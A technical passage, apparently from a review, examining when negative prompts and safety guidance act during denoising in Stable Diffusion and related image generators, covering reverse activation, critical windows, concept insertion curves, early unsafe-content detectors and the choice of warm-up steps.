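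A single Gaussian has one valley and no ridge, so there may be no barrier between "sky" and "sky with tower" in steps 1 to 3, when reverse activation begins and the noise in Stable Diffusion is at least eight times as strong as the picture. A barrier could form later, as the noise falls and different kinds of picture become distinct. It could also exist from the start, because the part of a prediction that concerns one object may be small enough to fit within the unexplained 1%. Wang and Vastola also tested much simpler models than Stable Diffusion 2.

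### Does the network push back?

The part of the explanation that Ban and colleagues tested is the inducing effect. They claim that subtracting a negative prompt makes the positive prediction itself push harder towards the object. They ran each positive prompt twice from the same seed:

1. In the first run they used empty text in place of the negative prompt. They also computed the negative prediction at every step, without applying it.
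2. In the second run they applied the negative prompt and recorded both predictions.
3. At each step of each run, they projected the positive prediction onto the negative one, to find how much of it points the same way.
4. They subtracted the first run's projection from the second's.

The projection is

P = (⟨ε(positive), ε(negative)⟩ / ‖ε(negative)‖²) · ε(negative)

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching elements, and the double bars for length. A positive difference between the runs means that the positive prediction has moved towards the negative one. Ban and colleagues averaged the results for 5 prompt pairs with 10 seeds each and found an increase. As printed, the difference is a list of numbers as long as the prediction, but their graph shows one value per step. Anyone who repeats the test therefore has to decide how to reduce the list to a single value, for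 example by comparing only the fraction in brackets.

The measure has a weakness. It uses the negative prediction to represent the direction of the object, but most of a noise prediction has nothing to do with the prompt. In *How Much To Guide*, Zhang, Zhang and Wan (2025) compared predictions with and without a prompt in four image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Averaged over 20 prompts, the two predictions had high cosine similarity almost throughout the run. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.)

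Suppose the shared part of both predictions has size 10, and the negative prediction has an object part of size 1. If the positive prediction gains an object part of 0.5, the fraction in the formula rises by about 0.005. If its shared part grows by 1%, the fraction rises by about 0.01. So a small change unrelated to glasses can affect the fraction more than a large change related to them. A cleaner test would subtract the empty-text prediction from the negative prediction in the first run, use the remainder as the object's direction, and measure how far the positive prediction moves along that direction between the two runs.

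Even a clean increase would need careful interpretation, because a denoising network removes whatever looks out of place, and that may include the change made by the negative prompt itself. Wang and Vastola's Gaussian formula shows this kind of correction even though it contains no objects. If something displaces the image along one direction, the next prediction points back towards the average. For a direction in which the pictures have a spread of 1, only about 14% of a displacement present after step 3 remains at the end of the run.

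That fits an inducing effect, but it doesn't produce glasses. In the Gaussian model, a displacement shrinks without changing sign, so an image that starts on the "no glasses" side of the average stays there. Reverse activation requires the network to overshoot, and the measured increase doesn't show that this happens. A control could use a negative prompt with an unrelated noun, scaled to give a push of equal size. If the positive prediction moves back just as strongly along that push, the result reflects general error correction, but if it responds more strongly to "glasses", the word's meaning matters.

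### Momentum or shared noise?

The last part of the explanation is the momentum effect, which keeps the picture moving towards the object after the negative prompt stops. Ban and colleagues compared each noise prediction with the one from the previous step for five objects, including glasses, a backpack and a ceiling fan. The cosine similarity reached 99.5% during the first 25 steps. They conclude that predictions tend to keep their direction, as a moving body does.

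The similarity would be high even without any such tendency. The sampler builds the next noisy image mostly from the noise just estimated, and the network then estimates the noise in that image. At step 5, noise still makes up about 97% of the image's variance. Successive estimates of nearly the same noise should be similar, whatever the picture contains.

If the Gaussian model's spread is equal in all directions, every noise prediction in a run points in the same direction, so the similarity is 100% throughout. Yet such a model can't generate glasses, let alone keep generating them after a prompt has stopped.

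Work on faster image generation found similar repetition inside the networks during ordinary runs. *DeepCache* (2023) compared internal features across steps in Stable Diffusion and two other models. For every step, at least 10% of neighbouring steps had features with a similarity above 0.95 to that step's own. *BlockDance* (2025) also reports strong similarity between consecutive steps in diffusion transformers, mainly in the shallow and middle layers. Both methods use this repetition to skip computation.

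A similarity of 99.5% can also hide the change that matters. Suppose a prediction has a shared part of size 10 and an object part of size 1. If the object part vanishes in the next step, the two predictions are still 99.5% similar. The similarity could therefore be 99.5% whether the push towards glasses persists for many steps or ends at once.

Small turns also add up. A similarity of 99.5% between consecutive predictions corresponds to a turn of nearly 6 degrees. Over the 24 transitions between 25 steps, turns in unrelated directions would leave the first and last predictions about 89% similar. Turns all in the same direction would total more than 130 degrees, so the last prediction would point largely opposite to the first.

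The word "momentum" can mislead, because an ordinary sampler stores no velocity. Dooms (2026), in *Fractals made Practical*, writes the deterministic update as a function of only the current image and timestep, so any lasting effect of an early negative prompt must be in the image itself. A sampler with real momentum needs an extra term, such as the one in *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which adds a tenth of the previous running value to nine tenths of the new one at each step.

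### What would settle it

The simplest control is a run with the same seed and no negative prompt at any step. If consecutive predictions are just as similar in that run, the 99.5% figure is not evidence for or against reverse activation. Ban and colleagues do not report this comparison.

A more informative control would track only the object's part of the prediction. After the negative prompt stops at step 3, the tester would keep computing the predictions for "glasses" and for empty text without applying them. The difference between the two gives the object's direction. The tester would then measure how strongly the positive prediction points in that direction, both in this run and in the run that never had a negative prompt. If momentum is real, the value should stay higher in the run with the negative prompt for several steps, until the glasses appear. If it is no longer higher by step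 4 or 5, something other than momentum produces the glasses.

The tester could also give each run different noise. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) used a small face generator whose sampler adds fresh random noise at each of its 250 steps. When two runs received the same added noise, their final pictures had an average similarity of 0.91, even though some pairs had different starting noise or came from models trained on different pictures. When the added noise differed, the average was 0.02, so the similarity in their experiment came almost entirely from the added noise.

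The same idea would work for reverse activation. Many samplers let the user choose how much fresh noise to add. At the standard full amount, roughly 30% of the noise variance entering step 4 of a 30-step run would be new, which should lower the similarity of consecutive predictions to about 85%. The tester would run each setting with and without the early negative prompt, using identical noise for both, and count the pictures with glasses over many seeds. If reverse activation were equally common at every setting, the 99.5% similarity could not be its cause. If it became rarer as similarity fell, that would support the momentum account, although fresh noise may also erase early disturbances by itself. Emmerling and colleagues found that replacing the added noise in the first fifth of the run changed the final face less than replacing it in the middle.

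A third group of runs should use an unrelated word, such as "umbrella", as the early negative prompt. Any disturbance in the first three steps can change a picture's layout, and some of the changed pictures will contain glasses by chance. The runs establish reverse activation only if "glasses" produces glasses more often than "umbrella" does.

### Using the effects on purpose

Golan and colleagues cite both effects in support of their method, which makes unusual objects by adding the name of each familiar object to the negative prompt as it appears. They think that the inducing effect, though unwanted when removing an object, can push a picture towards forms the model would not normally produce, and that the momentum effect then keeps it there.

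In a study with 25 participants, the method scored 4.55 out of 5 for novelty, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 1.75 with a prompt that asked for something creative. The method's objects were still recognisable as pets, buildings or whatever the prompt requested, scoring 4.50 against Stable Diffusion's 4.89. In a separate test, GPT-4o could not assign about 87% of the method's 100 pets to a known kind of animal.

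These results show that changing negative prompts can steer a picture away from familiar objects, but they don't isolate the inducing effect, which Ban and colleagues define as strengthening the positive prediction's push towards the named object. If that effect dominated, naming "cat" in the negative prompt would tend to bring back the cat, which is the opposite of what Golan and colleagues want. Repeatedly subtracting each familiar object as it appears would explain their pictures equally well.

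Ban and colleagues also use momentum to explain why the glasses appear after the negative prompt stops, while Golan and colleagues use it to explain the opposite outcome, in which the cat stays away. A simpler explanation is that the two groups applied the negative prompt for different lengths of time. Ban and colleagues stopped after 3 of 30 steps, before the negative prompt could act on its target. Golan and colleagues found that 10 to 15 of 28 steps were enough, and in Stable Diffusion 2 successful removals were complete by about step 10. By then the cat may be gone and the layout largely fixed, so the cat could stay away without momentum.

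One of their variants comes closer to the conditions for reverse activation. It used only the latest name as the negative prompt and dropped the earlier ones, so a word could be active for a single step. The images drifted back towards familiar objects. Across four categories, GPT-4o failed to identify the kind of object in 6% of these images, compared with 40% when the names accumulated and 6.5% for a plain prompt with no negative guidance. The dropped words may have brought their objects back, or the model may simply have returned to the objects it usually generates once their names were no longer in the negative prompt. Repeating the runs with unrelated words in place of the dropped names would help distinguish these explanations.

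## Finding when the model commits to a concept

Negative guidance can keep a concept out of an image only before the model commits to that concept. In Stable Diffusion 2, a negative prompt that started after step 11 of 30 (t = 633) did not remove the object it named. The cutoff varies by concept and model, so anyone who sets a guidance schedule needs a way to find it.

A model has committed to a concept once changing the prompt no longer affects whether the concept appears in the finished picture. The definition has to mention a prompt change because, with a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole picture before step 1 unless the prompt is changed partway through. How much such a change can affect the picture depends on when in the run it is made.

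### Switching the prompt partway through

Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, measure commitment by starting a picture with one prompt and finishing it with another. The method requires no training and no access to the inside of the network. For the concept "old", it works like this:

1. Write a base prompt without the concept ("a realistic photo of a person") and a concept prompt that adds it ("a realistic photo of an old person").
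2. Generate pictures from the base prompt with many seeds, and discard every seed whose picture already shows the concept.
3. For each remaining seed, run the base prompt up to step s, switch to the concept prompt and finish the run.
4. Ask a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about the finished picture, such as whether the person is old.
5. Repeat this for every s, and record the share of seeds for which the answer is yes.

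That share is the concept insertion success at step s. Plotting it against the switching point gives an insertion curve, which is high for early switches and falls towards zero for late ones. Görgün and colleagues used 100 seeds per curve and a small vision-language model, Qwen-VL 3B.

Discarding seeds matters because models add some things the prompt doesn't mention. Stable Diffusion 2.1 tends to put mountains in "a realistic photo of a landscape", and counting those pictures would make even a very late switch to "mountain" look successful. When too few seeds pass the filter, Görgün and colleagues also put the concept in a negative prompt while the base prompt is running. This may distort the curves for those concepts. The negative prompt pushes the picture away from the concept before the switch, and reverse activation suggests that dropping the negative prompt after a few steps could bring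 the concept back.

Two crossing points summarise each curve. Let τ be the normalised timestep, which falls from 1 to 0, and let C(τ) be the insertion success for a switch at τ. Then

τ_q = the smallest τ for which C(τ) ≥ q

τ₅₀ is the latest moment at which a switch still works for half of the seeds, and τ₇₀ is the latest at which it works for 70%. Because τ decreases during denoising, a large τ₅₀ means that the concept has to enter early. A smaller gap τ₇₀ − τ₅₀ means that the share of seeds for which a switch works falls more abruptly.

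With 100 seeds, the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 60% for a success rate of 50%, and about 60% to 78% for a success rate of 70%. The crossing points of a single curve are therefore only rough estimates, and averages over many concepts are more reliable.

Testing every switching point is slow, but a tester can reduce the work by saving the noisy image at each step of the base run and computing only the steps that follow each switch. In a 50-step run with a switching point every five steps, this takes 325 denoising steps per seed, equivalent to six and a half full runs.

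### Which concepts settle early

Görgün and colleagues applied the method to about 800 descriptions, made by placing roughly 100 concepts in eight settings each. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, PixArt-alpha (a diffusion transformer) and two flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev.

The order was similar in all five. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to enter early. Age and gender came in the middle, and accessories could enter latest of all the human features. The crossing points for accessories were:

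| Model | τ₅₀ | Step of 30 | τ₇₀ | Step of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 16 | 0.58 | 13 |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 18 | 0.53 | 14 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 14 | 0.62 | 11 |

Physical traits in Stable Diffusion 3.5 had a τ₅₀ of 0.69, which corresponds to about step 9 of 30.

Flow models generally committed earlier than the others, and their curves fell more steeply. Görgün and colleagues calculate τ from the number of steps completed, so "earlier" means after a smaller share of the steps, not necessarily while the image is noisier.

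A concept also has to be introduced earlier in the run if it is unusual for its setting. In SDXL, a cat could be added to a living room later than a horse could, and a baby could be added to a playground later than to a bus stop. Medical scrubs could be added later in a hospital than on a street, and the reverse was true for a suit.

If unwanted content behaves the same way, guidance would have to stay on longest in scenes where that content looks natural, because the model can still add it there late in the run. Görgün and colleagues did not test this. Their categories cover everyday things such as animals, clothing and weather, and none covers nudity, violence or other unsafe material.

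The curves don't seem to depend much on how they are measured. Four vision-language models gave closely matching results for animals in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Rewording the prompts shifted the success rates slightly but kept the same pattern over time. Combining concepts can matter more. "Female" and "sketch" could enter later together than either could alone, although most of the pairs shown behaved much like their individual concepts.

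An early switch is more likely to work, but it also changes more of the picture. Görgün and colleagues compared pictures before and after the change with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a common form so that their similarity can be calculated. The similarity was 0.93 when they switched at the point where 30% of switches succeed, and 0.77 when they switched at the much earlier point where 90% succeed.

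### Taking a concept out again

Someone who wants to keep a concept out needs to know how long the model can still drop it, which insertion curves don't measure. In an appendix, Görgün and colleagues reverse the procedure on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. They start with the concept prompt, switch to the base prompt at step s, and use the vision-language model to check whether the concept is still there. Their measure, "concept deletion success", is confusingly named, because a high score means the deletion failed and the concept persisted.

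Deletion tended to fail considerably earlier in the run than insertion, though the point varied with the concept and the prompt. Görgün and colleagues don't use the deletion curves as a main result because they found that confounding factors made them less stable and harder to interpret. One factor is that a run that starts with the concept prompt is already heading towards the concept, which makes removal harder. Another is that some concepts have to be replaced. Deleting "night" means turning it into another time of day, whereas a hat can simply be absent.

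The head start complicates a general study of concepts, but a safety method faces the same head start when a user asks for unsafe content from step 1. The deletion curve is therefore more relevant to safety methods, even though it is unstable.

Switching to the base prompt only removes the concept from the prompt, while a negative prompt also steers the image away from it. Negative guidance may therefore keep working somewhat later in denoising than deletion does. One test is to add the concept as a negative prompt at the moment of the switch and compare the resulting curve with the one from switching alone.

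The insertion curve probably overestimates how late a concept can be removed. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, accessories could still be added to 70% of the pictures at step 13 of 30, but Ban and colleagues found a deadline of about step 11 for negative prompts in the closely related Stable Diffusion 2. The two studies used different objects and prompts, so the gap is only a rough guide. Still, someone who has only an insertion curve should start negative guidance well before its 70% point.

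### Why features settle in short intervals

The theory of critical windows explains why a model settles different features at different times. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, start from an experiment in which one adds noise to a finished picture up to some level, denoises the result, and checks whether a chosen feature is still there. A little noise changes only details, while a great deal of noise leads to an unrelated picture. A critical window is a narrow range of noise levels in which the feature stops surviving. When generating a picture from noise, the model settles the feature as it passes through the same range.

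The theory treats all possible pictures as a mixture of clusters, such as brown cats, black cats and dogs. Suppose someone adds noise to pictures of brown cats and then denoises them. Li and Chen ask when the results will be cats of any colour, but still cats. That requires two conditions:

- There is enough noise that noisy brown cats are almost indistinguishable from noisy cats in general.
- There is not so much noise that noisy cats overlap noticeably with noisy dogs.

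Both conditions use the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For a small error ε, the first condition requires a distance of at most ε, and the second requires at least 1 − ε²/2. At noise levels that meet both conditions, the image already determines "cat" but leaves the colour open.

Clusters that are far apart stay distinguishable under more noise, so the model separates them earlier in denoising. The noising time at which two clusters merge grows with the logarithm of the distance between them. Li and Chen illustrate this with four clusters on a line, centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. If a point is noised slightly and then denoised, it returns to its own cluster. With more noise, it can end up in either cluster on its own side, and with much more, in any of the four. Denoising therefore determines the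 side first and the exact cluster later.

Their proof requires each cluster to have a single, fairly compact peak, and its error bound grows with the number of dimensions, which is large for images. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) removes both limitations with a simpler proof that also covers language models. Its error bound is ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2), where W is the total weight of the clusters outside the target group divided by the weight of those inside it.

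For two round clusters centred at μ and −μ, each with a spread of 1, Li and colleagues find a window around the noising time T = ln‖μ‖, where T is defined so that the picture's weight in the mixture is e⁻ᵀ. By then, noising has shrunk each cluster's distance from the midpoint to 1, equal to its spread. The window's width depends only on ε.

With ε = 0.1, the guaranteed "narrow" window runs from about 1.4 units before ln‖μ‖ to 3.0 units after it. That is wider than a whole run of Stable Diffusion, which covers only about 2.7 units because the picture's weight starts at 0.07. The theorem can therefore explain why widely separated features settle first, but users can't choose a step from it.

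### Two clusters, worked through

A small example shows how commitment depends on distance. Suppose that half of all pictures belong to a wanted cluster centred at m and half to an unwanted cluster centred at −m. Both have spread s in every direction. The sampler sees a noisy image

x = α · x₀ + σ · noise

where α is the picture's weight, √ᾱ, and σ is √(1 − ᾱ). Seen through the noise, the clusters have centres αm and −αm and variance α²s² + σ². The log-odds that x comes from the unwanted cluster are the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

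log-odds = (‖x − αm‖² − ‖x + αm‖²) / (2(α²s² + σ²)) = −2α(m·x) / (α²s² + σ²)

The probability of the unwanted cluster is then 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

Setting s = 1 makes the denominator α² + σ² = 1. For a noisy image at the centre of the unwanted cluster, x = −αm, the log-odds are then 2α²‖m‖². Near clusters have ‖m‖ = 2 and distant clusters have ‖m‖ = 6. At t = 700 in Stable Diffusion, where α = 0.29, the log-odds for distant clusters are 2 × 0.0841 × 36 = 6.06, which is a 99.8% probability that the image belongs to the unwanted cluster.

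| Timestep t | Step of 30 | α | Probability, near clusters | Probability, distant clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 3 | 0.12 | 53% | 74% |
| 700 | 9 | 0.29 | 66% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 15 | 0.53 | 90% | over 99.99% |

By step 9, the image almost certainly belongs to the unwanted cluster if the clusters are distant, but its cluster is still fairly uncertain if they are near. The centre of the window, where α‖m‖ = 1, falls at about step 5 (t = 833) for the distant clusters and step 14 (t = 520) for the near ones. Weather and style plausibly resemble distant clusters because they change the whole picture, while a pair of glasses plausibly resembles near ones because it changes only a small part.

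The example also shows why late guidance has to be stronger. To reach the midpoint between the clusters, this image has to move by α‖m‖. For the distant clusters, that distance is 0.72 at t = 900, 1.74 at t = 700 and 3.18 at t = 500. A push just large enough at step 3 would cover less than a quarter of the distance at step 15. For the near clusters, the distance at step 15 is only 1.06.

Unwanted content usually appears in fewer than half of all pictures. If only 1% of pictures belong to the unwanted cluster, the log-odds are 4.6 lower at every timestep. At t = 700, the probability is then 81% instead of 99.8% for the distant clusters, and 2% instead of 66% for the near ones. Any method that sets its guidance strength from this probability will respond later to rare content unless it corrects for the rarity.

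### Critical windows in Stable Diffusion

Li and Chen also ran the noising experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 250 pictures of cars in 500 steps, then added noise and denoised them. They used CLIP to label the background, size and colour before and after. They also tested gender in 200 portraits of a laboratory technician, using 100 steps.

| Feature | Change in agreement with the original | Timestep t | Step of 30 |
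|---|---|---|---|
| Background | fell by 25% | 960 to 980 | 1 |
| Size of the car | fell by 15% | 940 to 980 | 1 to 2 |
| Colour of the car | fell less sharply | 900 to 940 | 2 to 3 |
| Gender | from over 80% to about 50% | 800 to 840 | 5 to 6 |

In both the noising and insertion experiments, gender settles later than the features of the scene. But the noising windows are very early, and the insertion curves show that gender can still change until the middle of the run. The timings differ because noising measures when the image first carries enough information to determine a feature if the run continues unchanged, while insertion measures how long a new prompt can still override that information.

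Negative guidance is most useful between those two moments. The image already leans towards the unwanted concept, so the negative prompt has something to act on, as the delayed effect requires, but guidance can still change the outcome.

These measurements are preliminary because each comes from a single prompt and CLIP's labels are coarse ("big", "medium" or "small car"). The theory also assumes distinct clusters, but many features vary continuously. In Li and Chen's example, an orange car should turn red or yellow with less added noise than it needs to turn purple. Degrees of nudity or violence may behave the same way, so there may be no single moment at which a model commits to them.

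### When a detector can see it

A safety system that waits to act until a detector finds unsafe content in the half-finished image may act too late, because the model may have already committed to that content. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2026) ran Stable Diffusion for one step with a prompt about a girl covered with blood in a bathroom, then switched to "A dog is on the grass" for the remaining steps. The finished picture still contained blood, although the image looked like white noise at the time of the switch.

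This result comes from one picture, with no control run that used the dog prompt from the start. It also conflicts with most of the insertion results, in which a new prompt can still change the content much later. Since colour settles early, the first step may have fixed a large red area that the network later turned into blood.

Even a perfect detector would misclassify some images at this stage. In the two-cluster example, noise scatters individual images around the centre of their cluster. A detector given the exact distributions of both clusters would classify 76% of images correctly at step 3 if the clusters were distant, and 59% if they were near. At step 15, these figures would rise to 99.9% and 86%. Real detectors must also learn what unsafe content looks like under noise.

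Liu and colleagues built Wukong, a detector that uses SDXL's internal features during denoising to detect seven kinds of unsafe content, such as violence and self-harm. They report its performance as ROC AUC, the probability that a random unsafe image gets a higher score than a random safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

The AUC was above 0.7 on all three test sets at the first step and peaked within the first 10. At step 10, it was 0.95, 0.88 and 0.94. If the run has 50 steps, which Liu and colleagues describe as typical, step 10 corresponds to t = 800, or step 6 of a 30-step run.

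The result at step 1 doesn't prove that unsafe content is already present in the image. The internal features depend on both the prompt and the noise, so the detector may partly be recognising an unsafe prompt. OpenAI's moderation model, which was given only the prompts, scored 0.78 to 0.84 on the same test sets. By step 10, Wukong beat it on all three, so its features must include information about the particular image. That information is useful because the same prompt can produce safe or unsafe pictures depending on the seed. In Liu and colleagues' dataset, 90% of prompts gave at least one unsafe picture in ten, but only 54% of all the pictures were unsafe.

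Detectors that look at the picture itself seem to need more steps. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) converts the noisy image into a small picture, blurs away the finest noise and passes the result to a classifier trained on unfinished images. The paper tests this detector at step 20 of 50 (t = 600, or step 12 of 30) on nine image generators and reports F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that get flagged.

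The detector's F1 was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the five generators used in training, and between 0.74 and 0.88 on the four others. Among those four, it missed about a third of the unsafe images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. An ordinary classifier for finished images did no better than chance at this step.

F1 rose from about 0.75 at the early steps to 0.95 at the end of the run. If half of the test images are unsafe, the early score is only about 0.08 above the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging every image.

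Some of this delay comes from which image the detector uses. Yang and colleagues use the noisy image, but a detector can also use the predicted clean image, which contains much less visible noise. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, take that approach in three versions of Stable Diffusion and compare each predicted clean image with the finished picture. The CLIP similarity between the two passed 0.90 by step 35 of 50 (t = 300, equivalent to step 21 of 30) and 0.95 by step 40 (t = 200, equivalent to step 24 of 30).

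These thresholds are stricter than many detection tasks require, because recognising the main subject doesn't need a close match. Golan and colleagues found that a vision-language model could usually name the picture's content within the first 3 to 5 of 28 steps. Small or ambiguous unsafe details could take much longer to recognise.

The choice of detector therefore limits what a system can do after detecting a concept. Yang and colleagues tested their detector at step 12 of 30, when a system can still stop the run and withhold the picture. But in Stable Diffusion 2, step 12 is already too late to start an ordinary negative prompt. A warning at step 6, when Wukong performs near its best in a typical run, would leave enough time. Wukong's results and the removal deadline come from different models, so anyone who combines them would have to measure both on the same generator.

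## Choosing the steps when one object must go and the picture must stay

A negative prompt that runs from step 1 can change parts of the picture the user wants to keep, because in the opening steps it disturbs the layout while doing almost nothing to remove the unwanted object. Starting it later avoids this disturbance but leaves fewer steps to remove the object.

### What a late start protects

Suppose the user keeps the original picture's seed and positive prompt and leaves the negative prompt empty until step 5 of 30. With a deterministic sampler, the first four steps repeat the original run exactly, so any difference between the two pictures arises from step 5 onwards.

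By the weights given for the deterministic sampler, those first four steps account for about half of the total direct effect on the final picture in a 30-step Stable Diffusion run. Steps 5 to 15 account for about 37%, and steps 16 to 30 for 12%. These figures are a rough guide because they compare changes of equal size, but moving the start of negative guidance probably affects the rest of the picture more than moving the stop.

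Ban and colleagues remove an object by generating the picture again with the object suppressed. They call this inpainting, though the term usually means repainting part of an existing image. Their method needs the original model, prompt and seed, so it can't remove anything from a photograph.

### The window from step 5 to step 15

Ban and colleagues compared applying a negative prompt only at steps 5 to 15 of 30 (t = 833 to 500) with applying it at every step. They took 1,000 captions from each of six datasets and generated images from each caption with five seeds, for a total of 30,000 runs. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that answers questions about pictures, listed the objects in the images. They then generated the images again with negative prompts for those objects. GPT-4V judged whether the object was gone and whether the image made with the restricted window looked more like the original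 than the one made with the prompt at every step. People made the same judgements as a check.

| Judge | Object removed, steps 5 to 15 | Object removed, every step | First rate divided by second | Restricted window closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54% | 63% | 85% | 83% |
| People | 65% | 80% | 81% | 88% |

The removal rate was 54% for the restricted window and 63% for guidance at every step, but the caption in the June 2024 version of the study swaps the two. The study also reports the window's rate as a share of the rate for guidance at every step. Its figure of 85% fits 54% divided by 63%, while the swapped rates would give 117%. The same check puts the window's rate lower for all six datasets and both kinds of judge, and the accompanying text also describes the window as losing some removals.

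By GPT-4V's count, using the window results in about 9 fewer removals per 100 attempts, but the picture stays closer to the original in 83% of comparisons. That percentage doesn't measure how similar the pictures are, although the text of the study describes it that way.

Failed removals may inflate that share, because a picture that still contains the object naturally looks more like the original, and the description of the measure doesn't exclude such pictures. In the worst case, every one of the window's failures (46% of runs) counted as a win. Without them, the window would have won 37 of the remaining 54 comparisons in every 100, or 68%. If both measures cover the same runs, the window therefore still has an advantage, but it could be smaller than it looks.

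The human check was probably small, because for four of the six datasets, both human removal rates match whole numbers of removals out of 54 to 64 pictures. For Places, a dataset of scenes, the rates fit 34 removals out of 64 with the window and 49 out of 64 with the full schedule. The results also varied widely between datasets. The window kept 96% of the full schedule's removals on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 69% on Places.

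The comparison changes the start and the stop together, so it doesn't show which change reduces the number of removals. Two more schedules, one from step 1 to 15 and one from step 5 to 30, would separate the two effects. They would also show whether the likeness comes from the late start, as Ban and colleagues argue, or from using the negative prompt for fewer steps.

### How late other methods start

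Users of image generators found a similar trick by experiment. Stable Diffusion Art's *How to use negative prompts?* describes a portrait made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 20 steps, where the goal was to have the hair cover an ear. The negative prompt "ear" changed the whole composition once its emphasis, a multiplier on a word's importance, reached 1.9. The tutorial then used the negative prompt "the", which had no effect on the picture, for steps 1 to 10 and "ear" for steps 11 to 20. The hair covered the ear and the composition stayed close to the original. According to the tutorial, this works because the early steps matter most and later ones only adjust details.

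Step 11 of 20 falls between steps 16 and 17 of 30, well after the point where negative prompts stopped working in Stable Diffusion 2. One picture is weak evidence against that limit. Both results could hold if small local changes stay possible for longer than removing a whole object does, and the heavy emphasis may also have helped. The same tutorial switches after 30% of the run to turn a painting into something more like a photograph. The earlier switch makes sense because style settles early.

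Safety methods often leave the guidance off for some opening steps, called warm-up steps. Safe Latent Diffusion's warm-up ranges from 15 steps in its weak preset to none in its strongest. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detect-and-Guide* that safety guidance in the early steps moves the picture far from the one the model would otherwise produce. Their method uses only 5 warm-up steps.

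Detect-and-Guide can start sooner because it limits where the guidance acts. Its developers first adjust the text embedding of "nude person" on eight example images, until its cross-attention map marks exposed bodies. Before the adjustment, the map also highlighted the background and a cat. During generation, the method changes only the marked region and applies stronger guidance where the map's values are higher.

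Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each method alters harmless pictures by generating images for 1,000 everyday captions and comparing them with the output of unmodified Stable Diffusion. They used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. Detect-and-Guide scored 24, while Safe Latent Diffusion scored 23, 32 and 41 in its weak, medium and strong presets. Detect-and-Guide changed harmless pictures about as little as the weak preset, which waits ten steps longer, and removed far more nudity. The methods also differ in strength, and no run varied the warm-up alone. Even so, confining guidance to the object's region looks like a good alternative to a long delay when the region is known.

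*Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* recommends starting to steer the text embedding at step 15 of 50. In its example images, starting before step 10 damaged the content, and starting after step 25, halfway through the run, had little or no effect. The paper's advice never to start after two thirds of the run is therefore too lenient. A late start also spares harmless prompts such as "an apple".

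Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set You Straight*, tested a more drastic change. They guided the image towards the prompt as usual, then flipped the sign of the guidance term partway through:

ε(empty) − s · [ε(positive) − ε(empty)]

The 50 steps were numbered downwards from 50 to 1. A reversal at step 45 destroyed the structure of the picture. At step 35, it changed the person in the picture from a doctor to a model, or from a man to a woman, and the image still looked natural. At step 25, it altered only fine details. The reversal pushes away from everything in the prompt, so it suits a prompt with one concept better than a scene from which only one object must be removed.

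The table converts these starts to a common scale. It assumes 50-step runs for Safe Latent Diffusion and Detect-and-Guide, and evenly spaced timesteps throughout.

| Method | First step with the change | Timestep t | Step of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect-and-Guide | 6 of 50 | 880 | 4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 8 of 50 | 840 | 5 |
| Negative prompt, Ban and colleagues | 5 of 30 | 833 | 5 |
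| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 11 of 50 | 780 | 7 |
| Steering of the text embedding | 15 of 50 | 700 | 9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 16 of 50 | 680 | 10 |
| Reversed guidance | 16 of 50 | 680 | 10 |
| "Ear" as a delayed negative prompt | 11 of 20 | 450 | 16 to 17 |

Every start except the ear's falls between steps 4 and 10 of 30, before step 11, the deadline for negative prompts in Stable Diffusion 2. This agreement makes the range a sensible place to search, but it is not strong evidence for any particular step, because the support for steering and for reversal consists of example pictures and the methods push the image in different ways.

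### Building the delay into the model

Anyone who runs an openly released model can delete a negative prompt from the software, so Li, Lu and colleagues use the reversal to retrain the network itself, in a method called ANT. The training preserves the network's response to the unwanted concept at noise levels before the chosen reversal point and steers it away from the concept at later ones. Two further terms keep the prediction for empty text unchanged at all noise levels.

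An experiment that tried to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while preserving its ability to draw 100 others shows why the early steps need this protection. When training pushed the model away from the erased faces at all noise levels, without any protective terms, a face recogniser identified 1.9% of the portraits of erased celebrities and 78% of the portraits of the others. Limiting the push to the later part of the run raised these figures only to 3.1% and 81%. Adding all the protective terms raised them to 4.3% and 88%.

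Restricting the timing thus helped much less in training than one might expect. Li, Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the network uses the same weights at every noise level, so training it on late steps also alters its early predictions. A sampler doesn't have this problem, because omitting the negative prompt from the first four steps leaves those steps unchanged.

Describing ANT as a "mid-to-late" method is also imprecise. Its reversal points in training were 43 for nudity, 40 for celebrities and 47 for art styles. If these numbers use the same 50-to-1 scale, the reversals come after only 7, 10 and 3 of the 50 steps. The art-style reversal is earlier than the setting that ruined the structure in the sampling test, but it fits the finding that style settles before most other features.

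### Ordinary guidance also works best in the middle

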